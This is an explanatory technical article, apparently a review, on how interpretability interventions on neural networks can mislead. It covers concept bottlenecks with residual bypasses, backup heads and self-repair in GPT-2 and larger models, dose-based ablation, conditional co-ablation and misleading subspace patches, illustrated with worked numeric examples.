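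With a plain residual on CIFAR-100, randomizing the concepts lowered the model's accuracy by one percentage point, while randomizing the residual lowered it almost to chance. The residual evidently carried nearly all of the answer. On the bird dataset, the model with a plain residual needed the concepts almost as little, even though the concepts alone would have been enough to identify the species.

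True concepts still raised the CIFAR-100 score from 0.60 to 0.72, which seems to conflict with the result for random concepts. A possible explanation is that true concepts are exact zeros and ones, whereas predictions taken from another image may be vague and so have less effect on the readout.

The bird results show why models need to be tested with both true and random concepts. Two of the methods in the table reached 0.96 with true concepts, but with random concepts one scored 0.60 and the other 0.19. A researcher who tested only true concepts would have judged the two models equally dependent on them.

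The mutual-information penalty was the most effective remedy that Zabounidis and colleagues tried. During training, an extra network estimates how much information the concepts carry about the residual, and the main model is penalized for any overlap. Simpler methods remove only linear correlation, so the residual can still encode the concepts nonlinearly. The penalty did not reduce normal accuracy on CIFAR-100, but it lowered accuracy from 0.79 to 0.76 on the birds and from 0.72 to 0.67 on a set of knee X-rays.

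But relying on the concepts isn't always desirable, and a bypass can protect the answer when they are unreliable. In one version of the bird data, the concept labels were so noisy that a model without a residual did worse with the "true" concepts (0.37) than with the concepts it predicted itself (0.47). Models with a plain residual made little use of these concepts and scored 0.76. The penalty made the answer depend on them more, and the score fell to 0.73.

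In *Concept Labels Are Not Enough*, Huang, Lai and Yue (2026) examine an earlier stage, the internal features from which a model predicts its concepts. They divide these features into groups that tend to be active together and calculate two scores. Group coherence is high if the features in a group all relate most strongly to the same concept. Concept coverage is high if the features relevant to a concept lie mostly in one group. The overall integrity score is the square root of the product of these scores, so a high value on one can't make up for a low value on the other.

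Huang and colleagues compared three models on bird photographs. The model with richer concept representations had the highest concept accuracy, 0.915, but the lowest integrity score, 0.362. A standard model scored 0.908 and 0.500. Adding a training term that encourages separate groups raised integrity to 0.617, with a concept accuracy of 0.906. These figures come from a single training run per model, so small differences may be due to chance. The integrity score also does not directly measure the readout. A concept could rest on a coherent group of features while the answer came from somewhere else, so this score can't replace a test that changes the concepts. Huang and colleagues report that models with better integrity responded more to corrections, but this is an association across a few models.

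### Training the model to respond to corrections

Zabounidis and colleagues tried to make the residual independent of the concepts. Marcou and colleagues instead keep a known statistical link between them, so that a correction to a concept also updates the residual. Their model, Res-SCBM, treats the scores behind the concepts, z_c, and those behind the residual units, z_r, as one joint Gaussian distribution. For each input, the network predicts the mean μ of every score and a matrix Σ that describes how the scores vary together. After a person has set all the concept scores to corrected values z_c*, the residual scores have the new mean

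μ_r + Σ_rc · Σ_cc⁻¹ · (z_c* − μ_c)

The last bracket is the size of the correction. Σ_cc contains the variances and covariances of the concept scores, and Σ_rc contains their covariances with the residual scores. Suppose there is one concept and one residual unit, and the correction raises the concept score from the model's −1 to 3. If the concept score has a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.5 with the residual score, the residual score rises by 0.5 × 4 = 2. If the residual score started at −1, it would rise to 1, and the probability that the residual unit is switched on would increase from 27 to 73 per cent. If the covariance were zero, the residual score would not change.

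A correction can thus reach the answer directly, through the concept's own connection to the readout, and indirectly, through the residual. Marcou and colleagues note that the link between the concepts and the residual has to be moderate, because corrections can't update a residual that is independent of the concepts, and one that depends on them too closely only repeats them.

The link does not guarantee that the readout gives any weight to the concepts. Marcou and colleagues therefore added an intervention-aware loss, an extra term in the training objective. For each training example, they set all the concepts to their true values c, update the residual to match, and penalise the model if the answer is still wrong:

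L_int = average of ℓ( f(c, r̂ given c), y )

Here ℓ measures the error in the answer, and r̂ is the updated residual. This term is added to the ordinary objective with a weight of 1.

The worked example suggests why such a term might help. If r always agrees with m, the training data give no reason to rely on one over the other. If r sometimes has the wrong sign while m is right, a perfect fit requires both a + 10b = 1 and a − 10b = 1, so a = 1 and b = 0. Predicted concepts and the residual come from the same image, so they may often be wrong together. True concepts stay right even when the image is misleading, so using them gives the readout examples where the concepts are more reliable than the residual.

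To test the intervention-aware loss, Marcou and colleagues reduced the bird dataset from 112 concepts to 22 and trained models with 20 or 500 residual units. They then corrected a growing share of the concepts and measured how often the models named the right species. Without the loss, accuracy rose with more corrections in the model with 20 units but barely changed in the model with 500. With the loss, accuracy rose strongly and by similar amounts in both. All the models predicted the concepts about equally well, so worse concept predictions don't explain why corrections barely helped the larger model trained without the loss.

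The number of residual units also matters in a version of the worked example where the other route consists of n separate signals, each the same size as m and equal to the label. Gradient descent from zero gives all n + 1 signals the same weight, so m supplies 1/(n + 1) of the score. Flipping m then lowers the score from 1 to about 0.90 when n is 20, and to 0.996 when n is 500. Real residual units don't all duplicate the same concept, but a larger channel has more room for duplicates.

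The flat curve also shows that the Gaussian link was not enough by itself, because the model with 500 units and no special loss had the link too. Marcou and colleagues mention a limitation that could contribute. Concepts and residuals can vary together across images because their predicted means do, even if the model predicts little covariance between them for any single image. Corrections spread only through the covariance predicted for a single image.

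On the reduced bird data, the loss didn't lower the model's normal accuracy. With 20 residual units, accuracy was 68.2 per cent with the loss and 64.4 per cent without it. Correcting all the concepts raised accuracy above 90 per cent, compared with 84.9 per cent for a linear classifier that received only the true concepts, so the model was using information from both channels. The method's drawbacks are that it needs concept labels for training and that the covariance matrix grows with the square of the number of concepts and residual units.

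These curves measure the response to true concepts only. As the earlier bird results showed, a model can improve with true concepts and still get most of its answer from the residual. Zabounidis and colleagues trained their readouts on true concepts too, and a plain residual still dominated. This may be partly because a large residual makes few mistakes on the training images, which leaves few examples where relying on the true concepts would give a better answer. Replacing the concepts in Res-SCBM with those of another image would show how much of the answer still depends on the residual.

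### Removing the other route during training

Kalampalikis and colleagues use a simpler remedy in their model, CREAM. During training, they switch off the entire side channel at random with probability p, so the model must sometimes answer from the concepts alone. In the worked example, the score without r is a·m, which is right only if a = 1. With a = 1 and r switched back on, the score is right only if b = 0. Any p above zero would therefore eventually shift the whole answer to m, although very slowly if p is small. If the concepts are incomplete, the side channel remains useful for the missing part.

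Kalampalikis and colleagues measure the balance by estimating how much each channel contributes to the model's predictive success. They call the concepts' share of the total "concept channel importance". This share rose as they increased p, and it was below 0.5, the minimum they recommend, in models trained with almost no dropout. On a version of the clothing data with a complete set of concepts, models with a higher share gained more accuracy from each correction. Corrections would have no effect at a share near zero.

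In these experiments, a higher p slightly reduced accuracy when the concepts were complete. When they were incomplete, the models matched an ordinary network even with p close to 1. On the clothing data with eight concepts, CREAM scored 92.4 per cent with its side channel and 57.1 per cent without it. The side channel's output varied a great deal for T-shirts and shirts, which the concepts can't distinguish, and hardly at all for trousers and dresses, which they can identify. This suggests that the channel mostly supplied information missing from the concepts. Unlike Res-SCBM, however, CREAM doesn't update the side channel after a correction, so any copy of the old concept value in the channel still affects the answer.

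Researchers encountered a related problem in the mid-2010s when they began training variational autoencoders on text. Such a model compresses a sentence into a short code, and a second network, the decoder, reconstructs the sentence from it. If the decoder also receives the preceding words, it can often predict the next word without the code, and the training objective penalizes any information the code carries. Training often left the code empty, a failure known as posterior collapse. Early remedies hid some of the preceding words from the decoder, much as CREAM hides its side channel, or introduced the penalty gradually. Later research found that a powerful decoder is only one possible cause. The network that produces the code can improve too slowly at the start, so the decoder learns to use other information before the code is useful. Even simple linear models can collapse if their noise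 level is set too high for the data. One important difference from the worked example is that a probe finds nothing in a collapsed code, whereas the component m remains perfectly readable.

### A residual in a large language model

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, applied the bottleneck idea to Steerling-8B, a language model with about eight billion parameters. Just before the unembedding matrix, the model represents the final state h at each token position as a sum:

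h̄ = k̂ + û + ε, where ε = h − k̂ − û

The term k̂ combines the directions of named concepts, drawn from a library of more than 33,000. The term û does the same for unnamed concepts that the model develops in training, and the residual ε is whatever remains. The unembedding matrix is linear, so each token's logit also splits exactly into three parts.

Substituting the definition of ε into the sum gives h̄ = h, so with the residual fully present, the readout receives the same vector as it would without a concept module. The residual can carry anything the concepts omit. A direct edit to k̂ reaches the logits if ε keeps its old value, but if the program recalculates ε after the edit, ε changes by exactly the opposite amount and the answer stays the same.

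Madsen and colleagues apply dropout to ε during training to make the model rely more on the other two terms. They set the rate at 0.1 and raised it to 0.3 in a later stage. They also tried removing ε entirely, which by definition makes the concepts responsible for 100 per cent of each logit, but they kept ε because the model lost too much capability without it. Over the main training run, the concepts' share of the logits rose from 0.62 to 0.85. This share includes the unnamed concepts, so it doesn't show how much of an answer comes from concepts that a person could recognise.

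Madsen and colleagues steer the text towards a concept by adding the concept's direction to the residual stream in earlier layers instead of editing k̂, so that the change also affects h. In a test on 72 concepts after the main training run, a language model rated the steered text 1.07 out of 2 for the presence of the concept, compared with 0.91 when they asked for the concept in the prompt. But it rated the quality of the steered text at 0.97, compared with 1.59 for prompting. The method also worked poorly for rarer concepts, and roughly a third never became active at any strength. Madsen and colleagues attribute both problems to the model never having encountered such changes in training. They added a training phase in which they inserted concept directions and rewarded the model for activating the concept and producing suitable words. Like Marcou and colleagues, they concluded that a model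 must be trained with interventions before it responds to them reliably.

### Are discrete codes unsuited to answering?

Xun offers a different explanation, labelled as speculation, for why changing the library moved the answer by at most 0.0002. A sign bit is precise but holds very little information, which makes it well suited to determining where evidence should go. Using it to calculate the answer would connect every output position to a signal that is all-or-nothing and rarely updated. Xun suspects that this would add noise to the gradients, which training uses to adjust the weights. Gradient descent might therefore keep the discrete codes for routing and leave the answer to the network's ordinary weights. On this view, the separation acts as a regulariser, meaning that it makes training steadier.

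The worked example doesn't need this assumption, because the larger signal would dominate whether the signals were discrete or continuous. It can also produce effects as small as those Xun measured. If answers have a size of about 1, the version with one weight per signal gives a change of 0.0002 when r is 100 times larger than m. To match Xun's smaller figure of 3.4×10⁻⁶, r would have to be about 770 times larger, which seems less plausible. With two weights per signal, all starting at 0.001, r needs to be only ten times larger for flipping m to change the score by about 6×10⁻⁶. These calculations show only that the mechanism could produce such numbers, since Xun doesn't report the size of the competing signals.

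Res-SCBM provides some evidence against Xun's hypothesis as a general rule. In that model, both the concepts and the residual units reach the readout as zeros and ones. Without the intervention-aware loss, the 500 residual units still made corrections to the concepts almost useless. Discreteness can't explain why the residual had more influence than the concepts, since both are discrete, but the size of the residual can. With the loss, changes to the binary concepts strongly affected the answer, so a readout can use discrete codes. But Res-SCBM classifies images and gives one answer per image, so Xun's concern about gradient noise at every output position may still apply to language models.

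Xun's training objective has no term that rewards the model for changing its answer when someone flips a sign bit. If the prompt contains the same causal information as the library, the model can satisfy the objective without using the sign bits.

Xun predicts from his hypothesis that training a readout to use the codes should make training less stable. Instability alone would be hard to interpret, because an added training objective can cause it for many reasons. A more informative experiment would replace the sign bits with continuous numbers of the same average size and retrain the model. Edits should then change the answer if discreteness is the obstacle, but still have almost no effect if the codes merely provide the weaker signal.

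The opposite experiment would keep the codes discrete and either weaken the competing route, for example by randomly hiding the prompt's evidence from the backbone during training, or multiply the codes' signal by ten or a hundred. If the explanation in the worked example is right, edits would then gain influence with no particular effect on stability. If Xun's hypothesis is right, any gain would come with noisier gradients, which can be measured by comparing gradients across training batches. If edits still had no effect when the library was the only source of the information, neither explanation would fit, and the most likely cause would be a missing connection.

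Flipping the signs at intervals during training would help here too. In the worked example, the influence of m rises from zero to a low level and stays there, so an influence that grew and then disappeared would need another cause, such as the one Xun suggests. The experiment would have to exclude weight decay, a common technique that shrinks all weights slightly at each step, because it can cause the same decline without any discrete codes. A model that starts with a = 1 and b = 0 would drift towards the 1:10 mixture, which fits the data with much smaller weights.

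## What does it show when removing a component changes nothing?

In the model with two weights, the editable component supplied 1/101 of the score, so removing it would barely change the answer. But an experimenter who sees only the unchanged answer can't infer that the component's small share was the cause. A bypass, a missing connection, a backup and at least three other situations can produce the same result, and in some of them the model depends heavily on the component.

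| Explanation | Why the answer stays the same | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| No connection | Nothing carries the component's content to the readout | Trace the computation in the program |
| Bypass | The readout relies on another path | Remove the other path as well |
| Backup | Another component takes over | Remove the backup first |
| Cancelling effects | A later component subtracts what this one adds, and stops when it is gone | Hold the later component at its old value |
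| Saturated score | The score is so close to its limit that a real loss doesn't show | Record logits instead of accuracy |
| Unsuitable inputs | The component has no role on these inputs | Use inputs where its content should decide the answer |

Accuracy is particularly prone to saturation. Suppose an ablation reduces the gap between the logits of the right and wrong answers from 12 to 9. If these are the only two answers, the probability of the right one falls from 0.999994 to 0.9999, and accuracy doesn't change. The choice of inputs also matters, because most components are relevant only to some inputs. A component that stores the location of the Colosseum should have no effect on a question about the Louvre, so removing it for that question doesn't show whether the model uses it.

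### A bypass and a backup in numbers

Suppose two signals, m and r, both equal 1, and removing a signal sets it to 0. With a bypass around m, the readout calculates 2r − 1. If r is a backup for m, the readout calculates 2·max(m, r) − 1, so either signal alone is enough to produce an output of 1.

| Intervention | Score with a bypass | Score with a backup |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| Remove m | 1 | 1 |
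| Remove r | −1 | 1 |
| Remove r, then m | −1 | −1 |
| Raise m to 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Flip m to −1 | 1 | 1 |

Removing m alone doesn't change either model's score. If r is already gone, removing m still has no effect in the model that bypasses m, but it lowers the score from 1 to −1 in the model where r is a backup for m. Raising m to 2 also changes only the backup model's score, from 1 to 3.

Raising m does not expose every backup. Some backups compensate for a surplus as well as a loss, as in this formula:

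score = 2·[m + (1 − m)·r] − 1

When r is 1, the score is 1 whatever the value of m. The score's dependence on m shows only when r is removed (set to 0), which makes the score 2m − 1.

Joshi and colleagues use the term "equivalence class" for explanations that we cannot tell apart with the available evidence. After a single removal, a bypass and a backup are in the same class, but a second removal distinguishes them. In this example, no intervention on m or r can distinguish a bypass from a missing connection, because m is absent from the formula in both cases. Distinguishing those two requires examining the program or retraining the model.

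The last row of the table applies to Xun's experiment, in which he flipped stored signs instead of removing them. A flip has no effect in either column, so his result is compatible with a backup, a bypass or a missing connection. Flipping the signs after deleting the evidence from the prompt would help distinguish these. If the answer then changed, the library would be connected and the prompt would normally be acting as its backup.

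### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

Researchers first found backups in a language model while studying how it predicts which of two names comes next. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) examined GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. They gave it unfinished sentences about two people. In one, Mary and John go to a store and John hands a drink to someone, so the next word should be "Mary". Over 100,000 examples, the right name's logit was 3.56 higher on average than the wrong name's, and it was the higher of the two 99.3 per cent of the time.

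Three heads in layers 9 and 10, the "name movers", attend to the right name and copy it to the output. To remove a head, Wang and colleagues replaced its output with an average over sentences that had the same template but three unrelated names. Replacing outputs with zero gave noisy results. They didn't average over the original sentences because these all repeat one name, so the average would have kept the information that a name is repeated, which the model needs for the task. An ablation can therefore also change nothing because it failed to remove the relevant information.

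When Wang and colleagues removed the name movers, other heads began to copy the right name. They called these heads "backup name movers" because the heads did little of this copying in the intact model. They also found two "negative name movers", which lower the logit of the name they attend to.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured how well the backups compensate. On their prompts, the correct name led by 2.57 logits, and removing all three name movers changed this lead by only 0.28. Removing the name movers together with the eight known backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

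### Self-repair in larger models

Wang and colleagues suspected that training GPT-2 with dropout, which switches off parts of a network at random, had produced the backups. McGrath and colleagues found similar compensation in a seven-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family trained without dropout, so dropout is not necessary for self-repair, although it may still contribute to it in GPT-2.

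For each of 1,209 factual prompts, McGrath and colleagues replaced the output of one layer with values from 15 other prompts. They then compared every layer's direct effect on the model's preferred token before and after the change. In one example, ablating the attention heads of layer 18 increased the direct effect of those in layer 20. Compensation was strongest in the middle layers, where it restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit.

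Part of this compensation came from late MLPs, which normally lower the logit of the preferred token and lowered it less once the layer promoting that token was removed. Self-repair was most regular at layer 23 of 32, where a straight line relating the ablated layer's direct effect to the compensation explained 92 per cent of the variance. Almost all the compensation at that layer came from the MLPs, so it consisted mainly of their lowering the logit less, rather than of another component taking over the ablated layer's role.

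Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested single heads on ordinary text instead of whole layers on factual prompts. They defined self-repair as

self-repair = change in the correct token's logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head contributes 0.5 to the correct logit and removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Rushing and Nanda measured self-repair in Pythia-1B, a one-billion-parameter model, on a million tokens of its training data, then repeated the measurement on models from other families. Because a head matters on few tokens, they focused on the 2 per cent where its direct effect was largest. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the compensation exceeded the loss, so the correct logit rose when they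 removed a head that had been promoting it.

Some of the self-repair involved no other head or MLP at all. Before the unembedding, the model divides the residual stream by a number S that is proportional to its length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, which reduces S to a smaller value S′ and scales up everything that remains:

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · change in direct effect

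Suppose the correct logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21, so a 2 per cent change in scale offsets more than half of the 0.5 lost. For one head in a smaller model, S fell on 91 per cent of the selected tokens when Rushing and Nanda replaced the head's output with values from other text, on 99 per cent when they used averages, and on 100 per cent when they used zeros. They roughly estimate that rescaling offset around 30 per cent of a head's direct effect on average.

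A second mechanism resembles the weaker opposition that McGrath and colleagues found in MLPs. Suppose a head adds x to a logit and a later neuron subtracts 0.7x in response. Removing the head also ends the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. In Llama-7B, a single one of the last layer's 11,008 neurons often offset a tenth or more of the loss of one particular head. The neurons that compensate vary with the text. In a test on one head of Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest compensators on more than 16 per cent of tokens.

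Rushing and Nanda also question whether "backup" describes a fixed type of head. On more general text, the backup name movers sometimes copy names even when no head has been removed. They also start copying names when given the residual stream that the name movers receive. Both kinds of head may respond to the same signal that a name is needed, and the earlier heads usually act on it first and remove it.

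### Opposition that exists before the ablation

Most of these experiments compare an intact model with one missing a component. Those two measurements can't show whether a later component switches on at some point or responds gradually as the intervention gets stronger. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) therefore varied the strength of the intervention. They argue that what looks like self-repair is largely the release of opposition that was already present.

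Ahmad and colleagues asked four models with seven to nine billion parameters whether short statements were true. They paired each true statement with a false one that differed only in the fact asserted. In every model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, accounted for 53 to 57 per cent of the total effect on the verdict.

Let a be the core neuron's value on one statement and a′ its value on the partner. Their midpoint is μ = (a + a′)/2 and their difference is Δ = a′ − a. Replacing the neuron's value with v then gives a dose of

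λ(v) = 2(μ − v)/Δ

Suppose a neuron has the value 5 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner. On the true statement, a dose of 1 leaves the neuron at 5, a dose of 0 sets it to 3, halfway between the two values, and a dose of −1 sets it to 1, the partner's value.

| Replacement value | Dose on the true statement | Dose on the false statement |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | −1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 |
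| 0 | −1.5 | 1.5 |

Setting this neuron to zero doesn't make it neutral. On the true statement, this moves the neuron past the value that indicates falsehood, while on the false statement it strengthens the correct signal by half. Because these effects are opposite, an experimenter who averages them could conclude that the neuron hardly matters.

Mean ablation is closer to neutral on average, because the mean of a balanced dataset lies near the typical midpoint. It can still be far from neutral on individual pairs, especially when the two values are close together. If the dataset mean is 3 and a pair has the values 4.5 and 3.5, the dose is 2(4 − 3)/(−1) = −2. Ahmad and colleagues found that the median dose was close to zero for two of GPT-2's name movers, but individual doses fell outside the range from −1 to 1 on 8 per cent of pairs for one head and 40 per cent for the other.

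At each dose, they measured how much 81 later neurons and other directions contributed to the verdict. They replaced a direction's value with the one it took on the partner statement, under the matching dose, and recorded how much of the margin between "true" and "false" was lost. Between doses of −1 and 1, the contributions were close to a straight line:

contribution = own + γ·λ

The constant γ describes how the direction responds to the core. If γ is positive, the direction passes on the core's signal, and Ahmad and colleagues call it a relay. If γ is negative, the direction is a counterweight, and its contribution rises as the core's signal weakens. For example, with own = 0.5 and γ = −1.5, a direction contributes −1 in the intact model, 0.5 at a neutral dose and 2 when the core has the partner's value. After an ablation, the direction would seem to have started helping, although its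 response to the core had not changed.

Of the 81 directions, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, including 52 counterweights and 16 relays. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the contributions at two doses in between, with a median error of 9 per cent of each direction's range. On the name task, seven of the ten later heads that Ahmad and colleagues could test followed a line, all with negative slopes. A negative name mover had the steepest slope by far, at −0.886. The five backup name movers among the seven had slopes between −0.018 and −0.127.

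A straight line with a negative slope is good evidence against a sudden switch, but it doesn't establish that a component opposes the core in the intact model. In the formula 2·[m + (1 − m)·r] − 1, the backup's part is 2(1 − m) when r is 1. This is also a straight line with a negative slope, but it is zero when m is 1, so the backup contributes nothing until m falls. A component counts as opposing the core only if its contribution at a dose of 1 is negative. Many of the directions Ahmad and colleagues tested met this condition, but others were inactive in the intact model.

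The study is also narrow, covering only a one-word verdict and, in GPT-2, the name task. Ahmad and colleagues chose the 81 directions because they promote or suppress words related to truth, so the ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays is little evidence about the rest of the network. Rescaling explained at most 4.5 per cent of the compensation they checked, far below Rushing and Nanda's rough figure of 30 per cent. The two studies changed different components by different methods, so neither figure disproves the other.

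When compensation is gradual, the small effect of ablating a component is an accurate guide to the small effect of editing it. If a later neuron always subtracts 70 per cent of what a head adds, it also subtracts 70 per cent of any change to the head's output. But if a backup switches on only when the component is missing, an ablation can show no effect even though an edit that leaves the component active would change the answer.

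### Identical evidence, different roles

Gong and colleagues prove that, in some cases, better measurements of the intact model cannot identify a backup unless something else is also removed. A backup and an irrelevant component can match on all three measurements they consider: the component's value, how sensitive the output is to small changes in it, and the effect of removing it alone.

The earlier formula provides an example. Let m, r and n all equal 1, with the score

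2·[m + (1 − m)·r] − 1

The signal n doesn't appear in the formula, so it never affects the score. While m is 1, the factor (1 − m) is zero, so neither small changes in r nor removing it has any effect. The measurements for r and n are therefore identical, and any method based only on them must rate the two signals equally. Once m is removed, removing r lowers the score from 1 to −1, while removing n still does nothing.

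Gong and colleagues use this difference in their method, conditional co-ablation. An analyst first names a primary set, the components whose backups are of interest. The method then removes each other component twice, once with the primary set in place and once without it, and calculates

growth = size of the effect without the primary set − size of the effect with it

The size is based on the changes in all the logits, weighted by how strongly each affects the model's output probabilities. A backup should have high growth. Components that are irrelevant or that matter equally in both conditions have none.

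The comparison also measures interactions, meaning damage beyond the sum of the separate effects. In the example with max(m, r), removing either signal alone does no damage and removing both lowers the score by 2, so the interaction is 2. With the bypass, removing m does no damage, and removing r lowers the score by 2 whether or not m is also removed, so the interaction is zero. If the primary set has three members, a candidate can interact with each of them, with each pair and with all three together, which makes seven terms. Gong and colleagues prove that the change in a candidate's effect on the logits equals the sum of all these terms, so the total can be found without testing every combination.

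They tested the method on GPT-2's name task, with the three name movers as the primary set. The other 141 heads include the eight known backups. The table gives the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a method ranks a random backup above a random non-backup among those 141 heads. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Basis for the ranking | Score |
|---|---|
| Removing each head from the intact model | 0.603 |
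| Best gradient-based method on the intact model | 0.665 |
| Size of the effect without the primary set | 0.758 |
| Growth in the effect | 0.941 |
| Growth after removing the wrong three heads | 0.40 |

For the last row, they searched through 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 most similar to the name movers in depth and in the damage their removal caused. Removing these sets didn't expose the backups, so the method was detecting more than the general disturbance that any ablation causes.

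A ranking can score 0.941 even if some of the heads at the top aren't backups. Average precision, which depends more on the highest-ranked heads, was 0.557, compared with 0.098 for the best gradient-based method on the intact model and about 0.06 expected from random ranking. The comparison also favours this kind of method, because Wang and colleagues identified the known backups by removing the same name movers.

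A separate experiment doesn't depend on those labels. Gong and colleagues removed the name movers but kept the outputs of the heads their method had selected at their normal values, so these heads couldn't compensate. The correct name's lead fell sharply, which is direct evidence that the selected heads had been maintaining the answer. The method's main limitation is that the analyst must already know the primary set. If a component is a backup for something nobody has identified, removing the name movers won't reveal it.

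### Transplants and ablations can disagree without any repair

Self-repair isn't the only reason why a transplant can reverse an answer that a removal leaves unchanged. In the idealised model of *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, the score is a sum of components, and a short proof shows why the two tests can disagree. Let α_A and α_B be a component's values on inputs A and B, and let β be the weight the readout gives it. The two interventions on input B change the score by different amounts:

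transplant from A: β·(α_A − α_B)

removal: −β·α_B

The effect of transplanting a component depends on the difference between its values on the two inputs, while the effect of removing it depends only on its value on B. Neither effect limits how large the other can be.

Suppose a model's answer is the sign of the sum of two components. On input A both equal 1, so the score is 2. On input B both equal −½, so the score is −1. Transplanting either component from A into B gives 1 − ½ = ½, which reverses the answer. Removing either component from B gives −½, which leaves the answer unchanged, even though the transplant showed that each component can reverse it.

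Transplanting a component can also change nothing even when removing it changes the answer. Suppose the first component contributes −3 on both inputs, while the second contributes 5 on A and 2 on B, so the scores are again 2 and −1. Transplanting the first component changes nothing because its value is the same on both inputs, but removing it from B raises the score from −1 to 2 and reverses the answer. A transplant that changes nothing is therefore no evidence that the component has no influence, because its influence may be strong but the same on both inputs.

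The dose formula helps explain the disagreement in the first case. The component's value is −½ on input B and 1 on input A, so setting it to zero moves it only a third of the way, to a dose of ⅓. The transplant moves it all the way, to −1. Ablating with values from input A instead of zeros would remove the disagreement.

The proof assumes that changing one component leaves the others unchanged. In a transformer, removing a head also changes the input to the MLP in the same layer, so the exact formulas no longer apply. The basic point is still useful because it shows that a strong transplant effect and a weak ablation effect together aren't enough to establish self-repair.

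### Preventing the backup from responding

Philosophers of causation call a similar problem preemption. In the standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it. If she hadn't thrown, Billy's rock would have broken it anyway. Comparing the outcomes with and without her throw suggests that it made no difference, even though it broke the bottle.

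One solution is to hold fixed a fact about what actually happened, namely that Billy's rock never hit the bottle. Given that fact, the bottle survives if Suzy doesn't throw. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, apply this idea to language models. They give some components their values from another prompt and hold certain later components, called witnesses, at their values on the original prompt:

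effect = Y(a, M(a), W(a)) − Y(a, M(a′), W(a))

Here Y is the model's score, a is the original prompt, a′ is the other prompt, M is the set of changed components, and W is the set of witnesses. In the example with 2·[m + (1 − m)·r] − 1, the witness would be the part that the backup adds, (1 − m)·r, which is zero in the intact model. If an experimenter holds it at zero and removes m, the score falls from 1 to −1, which shows that m influences the score.

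When Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured effects without witnesses, GPT-2's name movers scored 0.14 and their backups 0.74, which would make the backups look more important. With witnesses, the name movers scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60. The 0.74 suggests that the backups were active on these prompts, because replacing their values would otherwise have had little effect. They therefore differ from the ideal backup in Gong and colleagues' proof.

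Experimenters rarely know in advance which components to hold fixed, and trying every combination would take far too long in a large model. Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore average the effect over many random choices of witnesses and changed components. Their program, JuntaLearner, learns which heads to include in the changed set, starting with large sets and gradually shrinking them. A large set may contain both a component and its backup, and changing both at once reveals their joint effect even without witnesses.

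They tested the program on five tasks in three models, the largest with eight billion parameters. The "kill" measure is the damage from replacing the selected heads' values, as a share of the damage from replacing all heads' values. The "net" measure subtracts the average damage to the other tasks. These tests hold no witnesses fixed, so backups outside the selected set can respond. JuntaLearner scored higher on both measures than methods that estimate each head's importance from gradients, and did at least as well as changing every head individually. Witnesses improved the results most in the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

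These results don't include a separate score for identifying backups like the 0.941 that Gong and colleagues report. Conditional co-ablation is meant to find the components that take over after a removal, whereas witnesses help measure what a component contributes while the model is intact. Someone who wants to delete a fact from a model needs to know what happens when nothing is held fixed, because the backups can respond once the edited model is in use.

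## Can an intervention create an effect that the unedited model does not have?

Backups can make a component look unimportant although the model relies on it. An intervention can also cause the opposite error, by changing the answer through a component that normally contributes nothing to that answer. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes how this can happen when an experimenter transplants only part of a component. Researchers often transplant only part because a component can hold many kinds of information at once, so they look for a single direction that carries the kind they are studying.

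### How a dormant direction becomes active

Let h_A and h_B be a component's values on inputs A and B, and let v be a direction of length 1. Transplanting from A into B along v gives

patched value = h_B + [v · (h_A − h_B)] v

The square brackets contain the distance between the two inputs along v. The transplant moves the component by this distance along v and leaves everything perpendicular to v unchanged.

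Suppose a component has two internal values, h₁ and h₂, which are (1, 0) on input A and (−1, 0) on input B. The readout calculates

score = r + 2h₂

where r arrives through a bypass and is 1 on A and −1 on B. The scores are therefore 1 and −1. The value h₁ varies with the input but is disconnected, because it doesn't appear in the formula. The value h₂ could change the score but is dormant, because it is 0 on both inputs.

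Take v = (1, 1)/√2, which combines the two. The inputs differ by (2, 0), so their distance along v is √2, and the transplant adds √2 · v = (1, 1) to the component. This turns (−1, 0) into (0, 1) and raises the score from −1 to 1, which is the score on A.

| Transplanted from A into B | Component's values | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (−1, 0) | −1 |
| h₁ alone | (1, 0) | −1 |
| h₂ alone | (−1, 0) | −1 |
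| Both | (1, 0) | −1 |
| Direction (1, 1)/√2 | (0, 1) | 1 |
| Direction (1, −1)/√2 | (0, −1) | −3 |

The inputs differ only in h₁, but a transplant along a diagonal also changes h₂. This puts the component in a state that neither input produces, and the readout responds to that state. Transplanting the entire component has no effect (fourth row), so the component does not pass information to the readout about which input it has received. An experimenter who saw only the fifth row might conclude that it does.

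An MLP allows many such combinations. In GPT-2 small, each MLP has 3,072 internal values but adds a vector of only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions, three quarters of its internal space, are disconnected. A signal in the residual stream also affects the MLP's internal values, even if the MLP has no role in processing it. Makelov and colleagues therefore expect to find misleading directions in most MLPs that lie between a component that adds a signal to the stream and a later one that uses it.

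### A misleading direction in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 small's two-name task. Heads in layers 7 and 8 add a signal to the residual stream that indicates whether the repeated name came first or second. The name movers, which are heads in later layers, use this signal to attend to the other name. The layer 8 MLP lies between these two groups of heads, and Wang, Variengien and colleagues had found that it contributes little to the task.

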